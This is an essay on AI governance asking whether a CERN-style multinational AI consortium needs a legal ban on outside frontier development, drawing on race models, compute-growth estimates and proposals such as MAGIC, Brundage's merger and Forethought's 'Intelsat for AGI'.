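# Why a CERN-style AI consortium still needs powers to prohibit outside development

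## What a CERN-style AI consortium is, and what CERN never had to forbid

"CERN for AI" is the common name for proposals for several governments to pool money, chips and researchers and develop advanced artificial intelligence together. They are modeled on CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, a particle-physics laboratory in Geneva that European states have run jointly since 1954. In most versions, the joint project, or consortium, would be one developer among many. In a few, it would be the only one, and everybody else would have to stop training the most advanced models. Those versions raise the questions of whether the treaty that sets up the laboratory must also forbid others from doing the same work, and who would enforce the ban, which CERN's founders never had to consider.

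### The laboratory and its treaty

Twelve states founded CERN because none of them could afford its research alone. As Morten Irgens and Holger Hoos recount in Science|Business, Europe's best scientists were leaving for the United States after the Second World War, and no European country could rival the Americans or the Soviets on its own. The main expense was the accelerator, a machine that drives particles to nearly the speed of light and smashes them into a target or into each other. By the early 1950s, the next useful accelerator cost more than any one European government would pay.

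CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) deals mostly with how the organization is run. Members pay in proportion to national income, each has one vote, and a new programme needs approval from two thirds of them. Under Article II, CERN does "pure scientific and fundamental" research, has nothing to do with military work, and must publish its results or make them generally available. Members choose which programmes to join and may withhold information if they think releasing it would hurt their security.

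Nothing in CERN's convention stops a member, let alone an outsider, from building a bigger machine. The only provision on duplicated work applies to CERN, which must try, so far as its aims allow, to avoid repeating research that its members' own institutes are already doing. On a literal reading, a member that disliked CERN's plans could start its own project and expect CERN to avoid duplicating it.

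CERN had many rivals. Brookhaven National Laboratory, on Long Island, switched on its Alternating Gradient Synchrotron in 1960, a few months after CERN's first large machine, and reached a slightly higher energy. Fermilab, outside Chicago, ran the world's most powerful collider from the 1980s until CERN's Large Hadron Collider overtook it in 2009. West Germany, a founding member of CERN, opened its own accelerator laboratory in Hamburg. The most serious challenge would have been the Superconducting Super Collider in Texas, with a design energy almost three times that of the Large Hadron Collider. Congress cancelled it in 1993, after part of the tunnel had been dug, mainly because of its cost and not because of any treaty.

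CERN could tolerate outside competition because physicists in Geneva could read Brookhaven's papers, and a result that two laboratories found separately was more valuable than a result from one. When Fermilab's teams found the top quark in 1995, CERN missed the discovery but could use the result in its own work. Competition could still do some harm. If the Superconducting Super Collider in Texas had been finished, it might well have found the Higgs boson first and made the Large Hadron Collider hard to fund. But that would have hurt CERN's budget and pride, not its purpose, which was to do good physics in Europe and didn't depend on how many competitors it had.

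### How developers train a frontier model, and what FLOP measure

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. It begins as a very large set of numbers, called parameters, with random values. The developer feeds in text split into tokens, each a word or part of one. The training program uses the parameters to predict the next token, compares the prediction with the actual token, and changes each parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After trillions of tokens, the predictions are good enough that the model can write, translate and program. Developers then usually train it further by giving it tasks and reinforcing whatever led to success.

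The cost of the main stage follows from a simple count. Calculating a guess takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and working out the corrections takes about four more. So, roughly:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

FLOP stands for floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. For a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, which was large in 2024, the formula gives 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of that period, can theoretically do about 10¹⁵ operations a second and perhaps 40% of that in a real run. One H100 would therefore need about 2,850 years. A hundred thousand would need ten or eleven days at the same efficiency, which is hard to maintain across that many chips. Memory is a second obstacle. The parameters alone fill about 800 gigabytes,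 ten times what one H100 holds, so the developer has to split the model across many chips that constantly exchange data.

A compute threshold is a limit in FLOP above which a developer must report a training run, submit it to supervision or not start it at all. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the model in the example is well over that line. Regulators like the measure because anyone who knows the number of chips, their speed and the planned running time can estimate the total before the run begins. But the amount of compute used to train a model is a weak guide to what the model can do. If somebody finds a training method twice as efficient, 10²⁵ FLOP will achieve what used to take 2 × 10²⁵. Researchers call compute adjusted for such gains effective compute, and a limit set in plain FLOP allows more of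 it each time training methods improve.

The economics resemble those of the accelerator. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) points out that the cost of training a model is the same however many people use it, while the cost of running it grows with the number of users. The paper projects that the leading training run will cost $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028, and that the leading cluster of chips will cost $20.6 billion by 2028. These figures are extrapolated from past growth, but even if the costs were half as high, a middle-sized country would have reason to look for partners.

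### Four aims under one name

People often use the name "CERN for AI" for different institutions. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) found five separate concepts in the literature and no consistent opinion on form, function or purpose. RAND compared the value of these concepts using Porter's five forces, a business-school checklist for judging an organisation's exposure to competitors, new entrants, substitutes, suppliers and customers. A cruder sorting by purpose is more useful for drafting a treaty: pooled science, safety research, catching up with the leaders, or being the sole developer of frontier models. Real proposals mix these aims, but usually one of them determines how much outsiders' work matters.

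A consortium for pooled science would be the closest to CERN. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2022) argued for a multilateral research institute with its own laboratory, housed at an established academic institution. A competing institute would take some staff and credit from it, much as Brookhaven did from CERN.

Chatham House, the British foreign-affairs institute, has described a CERN-like body for safety research that would coordinate work across countries and own the data centres it needed. Some of its staff would manage relations with commercial laboratories. Under this design, companies would continue to build models outside the body.

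European politicians who call for a "CERN for AI" generally want Europe to catch up. Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* proposes a European institution for AI that people can trust, arguing that no single European government or company can invest enough to compete in large general-purpose models. Abecassis and colleagues extend the idea to a partnership of "bridge powers", middle-sized economies with real but scattered strengths in AI. By their figures, the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%. In October 2025 the United States had 1,079,000 H100-equivalents (chips of all kinds, expressed as the number of H100s with the same performance), while the other G7 countries together had 79,000. The shortage of researchers is less severe, since 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other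 than the United States and China. Abecassis and colleagues want the partnership to reach the frontier and perhaps pass it. If it succeeded, the world would have one more frontier developer.

### The European plans at the end of 2026

Two European efforts could reasonably be called CERN-style, and neither excludes anyone. The larger began in February 2025, when Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announced a public-private partnership for AI "gigafactories", very large data centres for training models. She called it "akin to a CERN for AI", as PEX Network reported. The first plan was for up to five, each with about 100,000 advanced chips, according to the EIB, the EU's investment bank. By July 2026 the number was seven. According to an AFP dispatch, which ran as Income Magazine's *Pentru a rămâne în cursa inteligenței artificiale, Uniunea Europeană lansează o licitație*,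 the tender covers four sites with the equivalent of at least 75,000 high-performance processors and three with at least 100,000, for about €10 billion of public money and a hoped-for €20 billion of private money. Construction should start in early 2027 and the first operations in 2028. On 13 November 2026 von der Leyen still described the seven as in preparation, according to Report's *Costa* (2026), and said that technological sovereignty would require at least €500 billion. The sites will offer computing time to companies, universities and researchers, who will share the equipment but own the models they train.

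The other effort is an actual laboratory. On 2 December 2026, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, the Netherlands, Finland and Luxembourg launched the European Future AI Initiative in Paris, with the Commission's support. According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*, a public consortium, open to further states, will pool computing time and own a non-profit company that hires the researchers and picks the projects. The French presidency values the first phase at more than €1 billion. Of that, €800 million is to come over five years from private partners, including the American chipmaker AMD, partly as computing time and engineering help. The seven governments are also considering 100 million hours of processor time a year. The laboratory is due to start in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with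 private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

The yearly allowance would cover four training runs like the one in the worked example, which takes 25 million H100-hours, provided the hours came on comparable chips and in one place. Libnanews notes that the launch document names neither the sites nor each state's share. The whole first phase, including in-kind contributions, is worth about as much as the single leading run that Abecassis and colleagues projected for 2026. A budget of that size fits the laboratory's stated interests in models of the physical world, new learning methods and simulation, where it doesn't need to match anyone's scale. Its founders want Europe to compete in the AI race and have no plan to end it.

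France, Germany and the Commission had earlier prepared a European Frontier AI Initiative, which the Centre for Future Generations, in *Frontier AI initiative*, expected in the first quarter of 2026. In January, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *Europe's planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* that it would launch in late March. The December project has overlapping sponsors and nearly the same name, but it is unclear whether it is the earlier project renamed.

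Irgens and Hoos think the Commission misuses the CERN name when it applies it to its gigafactories and research grants. They have a stake in this, since both sit on the board of CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories that campaigns for its own version of a CERN for AI, and Hoos co-wrote the blueprint. They list six things that made CERN work, among them a binding treaty, independence from industry, purely public money, stable long-term funding and a single physical site. The December laboratory would not meet the funding condition, because most of its announced resources come from companies. Irgens and Hoos know the CERN model well and want a faithful copy of it, and their list includes no power over outside developers.

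CERN's own AI project belongs in none of these categories, because it is meant to give a physics laboratory a better research tool. On 15 October 2026, CERN announced a partnership with Mistral, the French AI company, to build a model called Flare. According to CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare*, they will train it on billions of simulated particle collisions, and it should replace some of the specialised programs that now reconstruct and identify particles. The partners gave no budget or timetable.

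### The sole developer

The remaining aim is of another order. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, argues for exploring a merger of frontier AI efforts into "a single highly secure, safe, and transparent project". Miles Brundage used to work on policy at OpenAI, so he knows what he is proposing to merge. Others have gone further or taken a different model: the MAGIC proposal, for a Multinational AGI Consortium, would give one body exclusive rights to the most advanced work, and another scheme borrows from Intelsat, the satellite organisation that governments set up in the 1960s. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI able to do essentially all the economically useful work that people do.)

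A merger of this kind removes only the rivals who agree to merge. New companies remain free to train whatever they can pay for, as do hold-outs, the states or firms that refuse to join or to stop. If the members gave up their separate programmes to end a race, one such developer close behind them could restart it. Publishing results made it easy for CERN to coexist with Brookhaven and Fermilab, but here it would help others catch up. The case for a prohibition, a legal rule against training above a stated limit without the consortium's permission, applies to this kind of project and not to the other three.

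## Deciding whether the consortium's purpose requires a monopoly

One test of whether a consortium needs a monopoly is what its members would lose if an outside company legally trained a better model a year after the consortium opened. A consortium for pooling scientific research would lose little, just as CERN lost little when Brookhaven competed with it. The company would probably publish less than Brookhaven did, but banning its work wouldn't give the members its results either.

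### Purposes that survive competition

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes institutions for two other purposes, safety research and access to advanced AI, neither of which requires a monopoly.

Their AI Safety Project would resemble CERN or ITER, the international fusion reactor in France. It would have a lot of computing power, its own engineers, and access to companies' most advanced models through agreements with them. If an outside company trains a better model, the project has a new model to study. Ho and colleagues worry more that companies would refuse access, because visiting researchers could copy a model's parameters or learn how to rebuild it. They also worry that the project would draw safety researchers away from the companies, where they can observe models as they are developed. A monopoly would remove both problems, since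 no companies would be left to refuse access or lose staff. But the project would then have to build frontier models itself, which is a different and far more expensive job.

Ho and colleagues' Frontier AI Collaborative would acquire or develop advanced systems and distribute them to countries that the market serves badly. One of their examples is Gavi, the vaccine alliance, which negotiates bulk contracts with drug companies on behalf of low-income countries. An outside company with a better model could be a supplier to such a body. Ho and colleagues also suggest, more tentatively, that a strong neutral coalition could calm a race between states by making falling behind matter less, and that it could reward states for accepting stricter rules by giving them access to its technology. To offer that reward, the Collaborative has to stay somewhere near the frontier, because few states will accept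 restrictions in return for an outdated model, but it doesn't have to be the only developer there.

Much the same is true of the European and middle-power projects that hope to catch up. A ban on everyone else would help them, but they can reach the frontier without one if they have enough money, chips and talent. If they fail, they will be in the same position as any company that can't keep up.

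Ho and colleagues give the policing to a separate body, an Advanced AI Governance Organization. It would set standards and might check whether states complied, through anything from self-reporting to inspections of large data centres. They allow that one institution could take on several roles, but their division is still useful to a drafter because it shows that governments can create a joint laboratory or an inspectorate without combining the two.

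A consortium meant to end a race needs a monopoly. If an outside company can legally train a better model, the race continues and the members are behind.

### The argument for a monopoly

The case for making the consortium the only developer has four steps:

1. A joint project is safer than competing companies only if it can go slowly, which includes stopping altogether when it can't show that the next model is safe.
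2. If others may carry on, they will overtake a project that goes slowly.
3. So the joint project is safer only if nobody else does the same work.
4. Some of those who can do the work won't give it up willingly, and only a prohibition will stop them.

The conclusion follows only if outsiders overtake the project before it finishes its safety work. It also relies on the unstated assumption that an outsider's carelessly built model is dangerous even when the consortium has a carefully built one that is equally capable.

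Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, reach the same conclusion from a different starting point, inspection. Some proposals of the time relied on auditors to examine a model after its developer had trained it. Hausenloy and colleagues think this is too late, because a model's abilities may improve quickly during training. They point out that governments don't wait for somebody to engineer a biological weapon before they control the technology. They conclude that somebody has to watch the training itself and be able to abort it, and they move directly from this requirement to proposing a single facility and a moratorium on all other advanced development.

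That last step needs more support, because an inspector in each company's data centre could also watch the training and abort it, and a licensing system of that kind doesn't need a monopoly. Hausenloy and colleagues make a point that provides this support later, when they discuss the limits of their plan. Safer designs carry a "safety tax", meaning that they may take longer to develop and do less. Connecting a system to the internet or giving it more computing power, for example, makes it more capable and easier to sell. Unsafe systems will therefore outcompete safer ones if developers are competing.

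MAGIC's programme shows how much safety work could slow a developer. Its researchers would start with the largest models of the time, at about the level of GPT-4, and try to match their abilities in designs that they could interpret and whose limits they could prove. Only then would they expand, slowly. If they couldn't prove a design safe, they would stop building and wait for new evidence or a breakthrough. No laboratory could do that for long while its competitors were free to continue. Inspectors in the licensing system could also order everyone to wait, but that would be a general prohibition, with or without a joint project.

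Other accounts of MAGIC make the connection with competition clearer. A 2023 TIME article, which presented MAGIC as a "CERN for AI", said that it would be illegal for others to pursue AGI independently and that MAGIC could ensure adequate safety because it had no competitors. In *Taking control*, Miotti (2025) argues that the worldwide cap on computing power ends the race, which lets MAGIC do its research without getting locked into one.

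Hausenloy and colleagues say in both their abstract and their conclusion that they don't address whether a moratorium is politically feasible or what rules would enforce it. They do sketch limits on computing power and controls on chips, and they imagine the United States and a few other countries starting with national moratoria that a treaty would later join together. At most, then, they show that an exclusive project needs a ban, not that governments could agree on one or make it work.

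Their precedents don't help much either. They mention that CERN keeps exclusive access to the Large Hadron Collider, but that doesn't stop anyone else from building a collider. They also cite the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer. It is a good example of a worldwide prohibition, but governments were replacing those chemicals with safer ones, and they didn't give one international body the sole right to make either.

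Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge more openly than most that centralising safety research could slow it down, since many groups with different approaches would probably make faster progress than one. As a compromise, they suggest a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. This would restore some of the variety but weaken security, and outsiders would still need permission to do the work.

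### Where the critics disagree

Much of Brundage's case for merging the leading developers doesn't depend on speed, so he would reject the claim that a joint project is safer only if it can go slowly. At present the best security engineer and the best safety researcher each help only one company, which may not be the one with the most capable model. In a merged project they would work on the same system. Companies would attack each other's models to find faults before anyone else did, and outside scientists could study the most advanced models in a secure setting. All this would reduce the risk of theft and careless mistakes even if the project moved as fast as its members do now. It would help less with problems that nobody yet knows how to solve, such as controlling a system far more intelligent than people, where time may matter more than staff.

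He would also deny that outsiders must overtake a slow project. In his plan, members would first develop highly secure chips and data centres, then work together on safety and agree on how to scale up, then train models well beyond human ability, and finally distribute weaker versions around the world. By the time they scaled up, they would be so far ahead that a small competitor couldn't succeed even if it ignored safety completely. To protect the lead, Brundage suggests dividing the technical secrets among the staff, so that anyone who left could take only some of them. Competing with the project "may or may not be illegal", depending on how far along it is. Countries that hadn't joined might not be obliged to stop, and members would monitor them through surveillance and espionage, as they already do.

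But Brundage also considers that the safety problems might take longer than planned. He says the project could then slow down, but the number and skill of the outsiders may limit how much and for how long. He concludes that the joint project is not sufficient on its own. So he and Hausenloy and colleagues agree in principle that outsiders can overtake a project that waits, but they disagree about how long its lead would last compared with the time needed to solve the safety problems.

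Brundage also asks whether the danger comes from having weaker AI than an opponent or from a certain level of ability in itself. In the first case, a project that stays ahead can defend its members, but in the second, an outsider who reaches that level later is still dangerous. He thinks that more computing power will always be an advantage, but he suspects that the ability to make new biological weapons is risky however much AI the defenders have. A lead gives the members time to prepare for such weapons, for instance with vaccines or better ventilation, but it doesn't stop an outsider from learning to make them.

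Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, object from the opposite position, because they don't think stopping everyone else is a reason to let a consortium continue. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. They accept that a developer who stops alone will soon be behind, and they want a worldwide halt. Their plan includes a joint project under worldwide monitoring only as one possible condition for lifting that halt.

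Some people also dispute the last step, because they think that money, control of the chip supply or the benefits of membership could make the consortium the only developer without a law prohibiting others from developing AI. Anyone who considers the dangers of advanced AI small will reject the first step, because the argument gives them no reason to want a slower project.

### The consortium as one more team

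*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) explains with a mathematical model why competitors would neglect safety. In the model, n teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so taking precautions makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

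A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the level of enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The upper limit on capability, μ, determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is large, a team gains little by taking risks.

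In the simplest case no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same level of safety, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. Against that, it has an extra risk ε of causing a disaster in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

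s × e / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (e × n)

The probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(e × n), or zero if μ is at least e × n.

With μ = 1 and e = 1, five competing companies each choose a safety level of 1/5, and the probability of disaster is 80%. If governments create a consortium that competes with them, there are six teams, safety falls to 1/6, and the probability of disaster rises to 83%. If the consortium instead absorbs four of the five companies, two teams remain and the probability of disaster is 50%. If it absorbs all five, it has no competitors and so no reason to cut corners.

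A consortium founded for safety would presumably not behave like the others, so suppose it insists on complete safety while the five companies stay at a safety level of 1/5. Its score is its capability minus 1, and the best company's is its own capability minus 0.2. The consortium therefore wins only if its capability exceeds the best company's by more than 0.8. With random capabilities between 0 and 1, this happens about once in 94,000 races. The consortium does almost no harm in this version, but a company almost always builds the winning AI.

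A consortium without a monopoly could do better in two ways. It could reduce enmity, which Armstrong and colleagues think governments can do by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects. In the six-team race, bringing e below 5/6 would more than make up for the extra team. Or it could have a large lead. When every team knows all the capabilities, the best team can maintain a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead in capability over the second. The second team could still win by cutting its own safety to more than Δ below the leader's, but at that level the extra risk of disaster outweighs the gain. With e = 1, a lead of 0.5 allows a safety level of 50%. With e = 0.5, the same lead allows complete safety, which illustrates Brundage's case in a simple form.

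Additional teams reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. For μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the formula gives a probability of disaster of 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this situation, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are five teams. But both probabilities are low, so nobody in that position would have much reason to found a consortium.

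Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging groups to merge is the most helpful way to reduce their number. Their model assumes that precautions slow a team down, so it isn't evidence for that claim. It also keeps the number of teams fixed, although staff who disliked a merger could leave and found a new company. The model doesn't include time, so a drafter can't use it to estimate how long a consortium with a lead could safely wait.

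### How long a lead lasts

A simple calculation gives a rough answer. Let R be the consortium's lead in effective compute, and let g be the factor by which the nearest outsider's effective compute grows each year. If the consortium stands still, the outsider catches up when its growth has multiplied to R:

months = 12 × ln(R) / ln(g)

A reasonable starting value for g is 15. The computing power used in the largest training runs has been growing about fivefold a year. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate that better algorithms reduce the operations needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. Multiplying the two rates gives 15. The table also includes a slower case and a case with twice the growth, which might occur if AI systems begin to speed up AI research.

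| Yearly growth of the nearest outsider | 3x lead | 10x lead | 100x lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5x (hardware 2.5x, algorithms 3x) | 6.5 months | 13.7 months | 27.4 months |
| 15x (hardware 5x, algorithms 3x) | 4.9 months | 10.2 months | 20.4 months |
| 30x | 3.9 months | 8.1 months | 16.2 months |

The time a lead lasts grows only with the logarithm of its size. At 15x annual growth, going from a tenfold to a twentyfold lead adds about three months, which makes it hard to stay ahead by outspending rivals.

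The newest estimates support the fivefold figure for hardware, at least for now. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research organisation Epoch AI updated on 5 November 2026, still gives growth of 5x a year for frontier language models. Epoch AI's summary of its findings gives a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. Across that interval, a tenfold lead lasts between 9.6 and 11.1 months, so the uncertainty hardly matters. Spending is growing a little more slowly. In a finding dated 18 November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that spending on compute is growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI. But a dollar buys more computation each year, so compute should grow faster than spending.

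The fivefold growth is less certain to continue. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5x a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The leading companies can grow faster than that only by taking a larger share of the world's chips, and Epoch AI expects that their growth could depend more directly on total production within a few years. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the increase in scale since 2018. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense and that developers will reach that limit around 2027. If nothing replaces the 1.4x a year that longer runs have contributed, g would fall to about 11, and a tenfold lead would last nearly twelve months.

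These rates all describe the leading companies or the whole market, but the consortium needs the rate for its nearest outsider, which may not be a leading company or typical of the market. A hold-out that can't buy the best chips will grow more slowly. But Epoch AI points out that many of the world's AI chips aren't used by the leading companies, and a determined government could collect existing chips and advance in one jump. If a paused consortium stopped buying chips, they might even become cheaper for its rivals.

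The calculation makes other assumptions that could easily be wrong. It treats equal effective compute as equal ability. It assumes that the outsider doesn't steal the consortium's parameters. Theft would eliminate the lead immediately, so Brundage has good reason to put security first. The calculation also assumes that algorithms improve steadily, but progress sometimes comes in leaps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone reduced the required operations by a factor of 7.2. An outsider who found a comparable improvement would erase almost nine of the ten months that a tenfold lead provides.

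It is too pessimistic to assume that a consortium would make no progress after it stopped training larger models, because it might still improve its methods. If better methods gave it threefold growth a year while the outsider kept growing 15-fold, the outsider would close the gap by only a factor of five a year, and a tenfold lead would last about 17 months. But the consortium would gain those extra months only by continuing to become more capable, though more slowly. They wouldn't be available if it had to stop because its model was already too capable to control.

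### What the measured gaps suggest

Actual gaps between developers are short. The best measurements compare closed models, which only their developers hold, with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had lagged the closed frontier by an average of four months since January. The measure was its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was three months. At 15x annual growth, a four-month lag is a lead of only about 2.5x in effective compute.

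Four months may be too low. The average gap was 8 points on the index, which is nearly seven months of progress at the frontier's recent rate of 14 points a year. The lag is also longer in some fields. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that open-weight models trail by six to seven months in cyber capabilities, and a September finding that they trail by about seven months on a test of visual reasoning. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public with private tests and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that private tests can overstate the gap, because the people who run them sometimes use outside hosting services that make the open models perform worse. Four to eight months seems a fair estimate.

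Even that may overstate a consortium's lead, because its nearest outside competitor could be another company with a closed model, which might be only weeks behind. However, open-weight developers can learn from what the leaders release, so they might slow down too if the leaders stopped. A measured lag is therefore a guide to how long a pause could last, but pausing would change the conditions under which the lag was measured.

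Scher and colleagues roughly estimate the effect of a pause. If only the United States paused, they think the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. An agreement between the United States and China without worldwide enforcement would probably last a couple of years before the next developer caught up. Six months fits the measured gaps. Two years would imply a lead of 225x at 15x annual growth, or 56x at the slowest rate in the table, which is possible if the third-placed country has very few chips. A consortium's membership therefore matters more than its budget. A consortium that merges four of five equal companies has at most four times the hardware of the fifth, which gives it a lead of about six months. Bringing in the other superpower could give it two years.

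Whether that is enough depends on how long the safety work takes, and nobody has a good estimate. If the consortium only needs a few months now and then to test a model or repair a fault, a design like Brundage's could work without a prohibition, provided the members had pooled enough computing power beforehand and nobody stole the results. If it needs years, it can't rely on a lead. Scher and colleagues think even a five-year pause might not be enough, and want an agreement that could last for decades. To pause for five years without being overtaken by an outsider that grew 15x a year, a consortium would need a lead of about 760,000x, or about 24,000x if the outsider grew 7.5x a year.

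## Testing ways to keep a monopoly without a ban

A consortium whose lead is too short for its safety work has to keep other developers away from the frontier, most obviously with a law against outside development. Several people who favour a single project hope to manage with little or no legal prohibition, by outspending the competition, buying up the chips, absorbing the existing developers, or rewarding states for staying out. These methods all work on people who cooperate, so the test is whether they also work on someone who refuses.

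Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) combines most of these ideas. Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the transition to advanced AI, presents the note as unfinished work that the author doesn't plan to continue. An appendix contains a plain-English draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI", named after the satellite organisation. Forethought wants the project to have at least a short-term monopoly on developing AGI, and would accept one that exists only in practice. It thinks being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable.

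### Outspending the competition

Forethought would have the project pay for training runs that are, for example, 3 or 10 times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. Governments have some advantages here, because they can commit in advance to buying very large numbers of chips, which gives Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC a reason to expand. They can also commission power stations and waive the environmental and zoning rules that delay data centres.

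Cost alone already excludes most potential rivals. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield, who works on AI governance at Cambridge, estimated that a frontier training run cost $10 million to $100 million at the time and would cost $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade if the trend continued. The chips and buildings typically cost about ten times as much as the run. Belfield concluded that these prices rule out universities, start-ups and open-source groups. They also rule out almost every company apart from Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, the AI developers that rely on such companies for computing power, and their Chinese equivalents.

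Unfortunately, those are the developers a consortium most needs to stop, and they have a lot of money. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, reported that the four companies planned to invest 77% more than the year before. Amazon has since raised its plan to about $220 billion, according to *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year* (Fortune, 2026). A cluster ten times larger than the leading one that Abecassis and colleagues projected for 2028 would cost $206 billion. Amazon and at least one of the other three could afford that with a single year's investment, although Amazon won't put the whole sum into one cluster because it also has warehouses to build and customers to serve.

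This makes "3 or 10 times larger than would happen otherwise" an unstable target. The size of today's largest run reflects what companies think is worth spending on a single model. If governments announced a run ten times larger, a rival might concentrate its chips on one run too, and the project would then have to spend more to restore its lead.

Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade and doubts that governments would put that much into one project, let alone $10 trillion. The $1 trillion estimate seems too high. If the growth that Abecassis and colleagues project up to 2028 continued for two more years, the largest run would cost about $40 billion. A trillion dollars is closer to the speculative price of an entire cluster that Belfield mentions. But even at the lower figure, Forethought is right that the longer governments wait, the more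 a decisive lead will cost them.

Gaining a lead with a larger run also brings dangerous models forward. At the 15-fold yearly growth assumed earlier, a run ten times larger than anyone else's produces a model about ten months before it would otherwise have existed. The project can then pause for ten months before its rivals catch up, which leaves the world where it would have been without the project. Forethought gladly accepts that larger runs would speed up AI development in return for more control. A footnote in the newsletter version, *An international project to develop AGI*, explains why. The author expects people to get far more safety work done once AI systems can do research themselves, so a month after that point is worth more than a month before it. This is reasonable if the project can control those systems well enough to use them, but it only changes how the time is used and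 doesn't add any.

Cost is an even weaker barrier if the danger depends on a model's absolute ability rather than on how it compares with the project's best model. With the threefold yearly gain from better algorithms alone, a developer with a hundredth of the project's computing power could match one of the project's models about four years later. It would do so sooner if chips became cheaper or it raised more money.

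If a consortium only outspends its rivals, they can carry on without penalty, some months or years behind. That lead may be enough if the consortium wants only what Forethought asks for, which is a few pauses of a few months each.

### Buying up the chips

The calculation changes if the project's purchases leave fewer chips for everyone else. Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and the leading Western companies, including the AI developers, Nvidia, TSMC and the Dutch equipment maker ASML. He thinks the F-35 fighter programme is a better model than CERN, because frontier AI has military uses and the partners would have to guard it. The American government would probably make the decisions and consult the others, and the data centres would be in the United States.

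The partnership would grow in stages:

1. The members agree on a pilot and promise to buy the next generation of AI chips, because other customers will already have ordered the current one.
2. They build a cluster and train one frontier model as a demonstration of good practice.
3. If that goes well, they repeat it with each new generation of chips, every one or two years.
4. Manufacturers sell their best chips preferentially to the partnership, and perhaps eventually to nobody else for a specified period. The remaining private and national projects join.
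5. The members negotiate with adversaries, who might inspect the project but wouldn't belong to it.

When the partnership moved to newer chips, it would sell or transfer the old ones to licensed organisations in member states. Belfield says stage four wouldn't amount to "banning" private developers from frontier training. They could join the partnership, build on its models, or train smaller models of their own.

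The partnership could try to get exclusive access to the newest chips through ordinary commercial contracts. Nvidia could agree to sell its newest chip only to the partnership if it were paid enough to make up for losing nearly all its other large customers. But that contract would bind only Nvidia. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, so the partnership would need similar agreements with them, or with the factories that make chips for several designers. Chinese manufacturers wouldn't sign such an agreement.

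An exclusive contract also wouldn't affect chips that outsiders already own. A company with 100,000 H100s could do 10²⁷ operations, the limit in Forethought's draft treaty, in about nine and a half months at the efficiency assumed earlier. Older chips can also replace newer ones to some extent. An H100 does roughly three times as many operations a second as the older A100, so a developer restricted to A100s needs about three times as many chips, along with more electricity and wiring. This is a serious handicap, but a rich company or a state could overcome it.

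Any licensee that receives the partnership's old chips could also resell them to an outsider at a profit. The partnership could forbid this in its contracts and sue whoever broke them, but it would first have to find the chips. Only governments can stop chips at a border, inspect a data centre whose owner objects, or punish a buyer who never signed a contract with the partnership.

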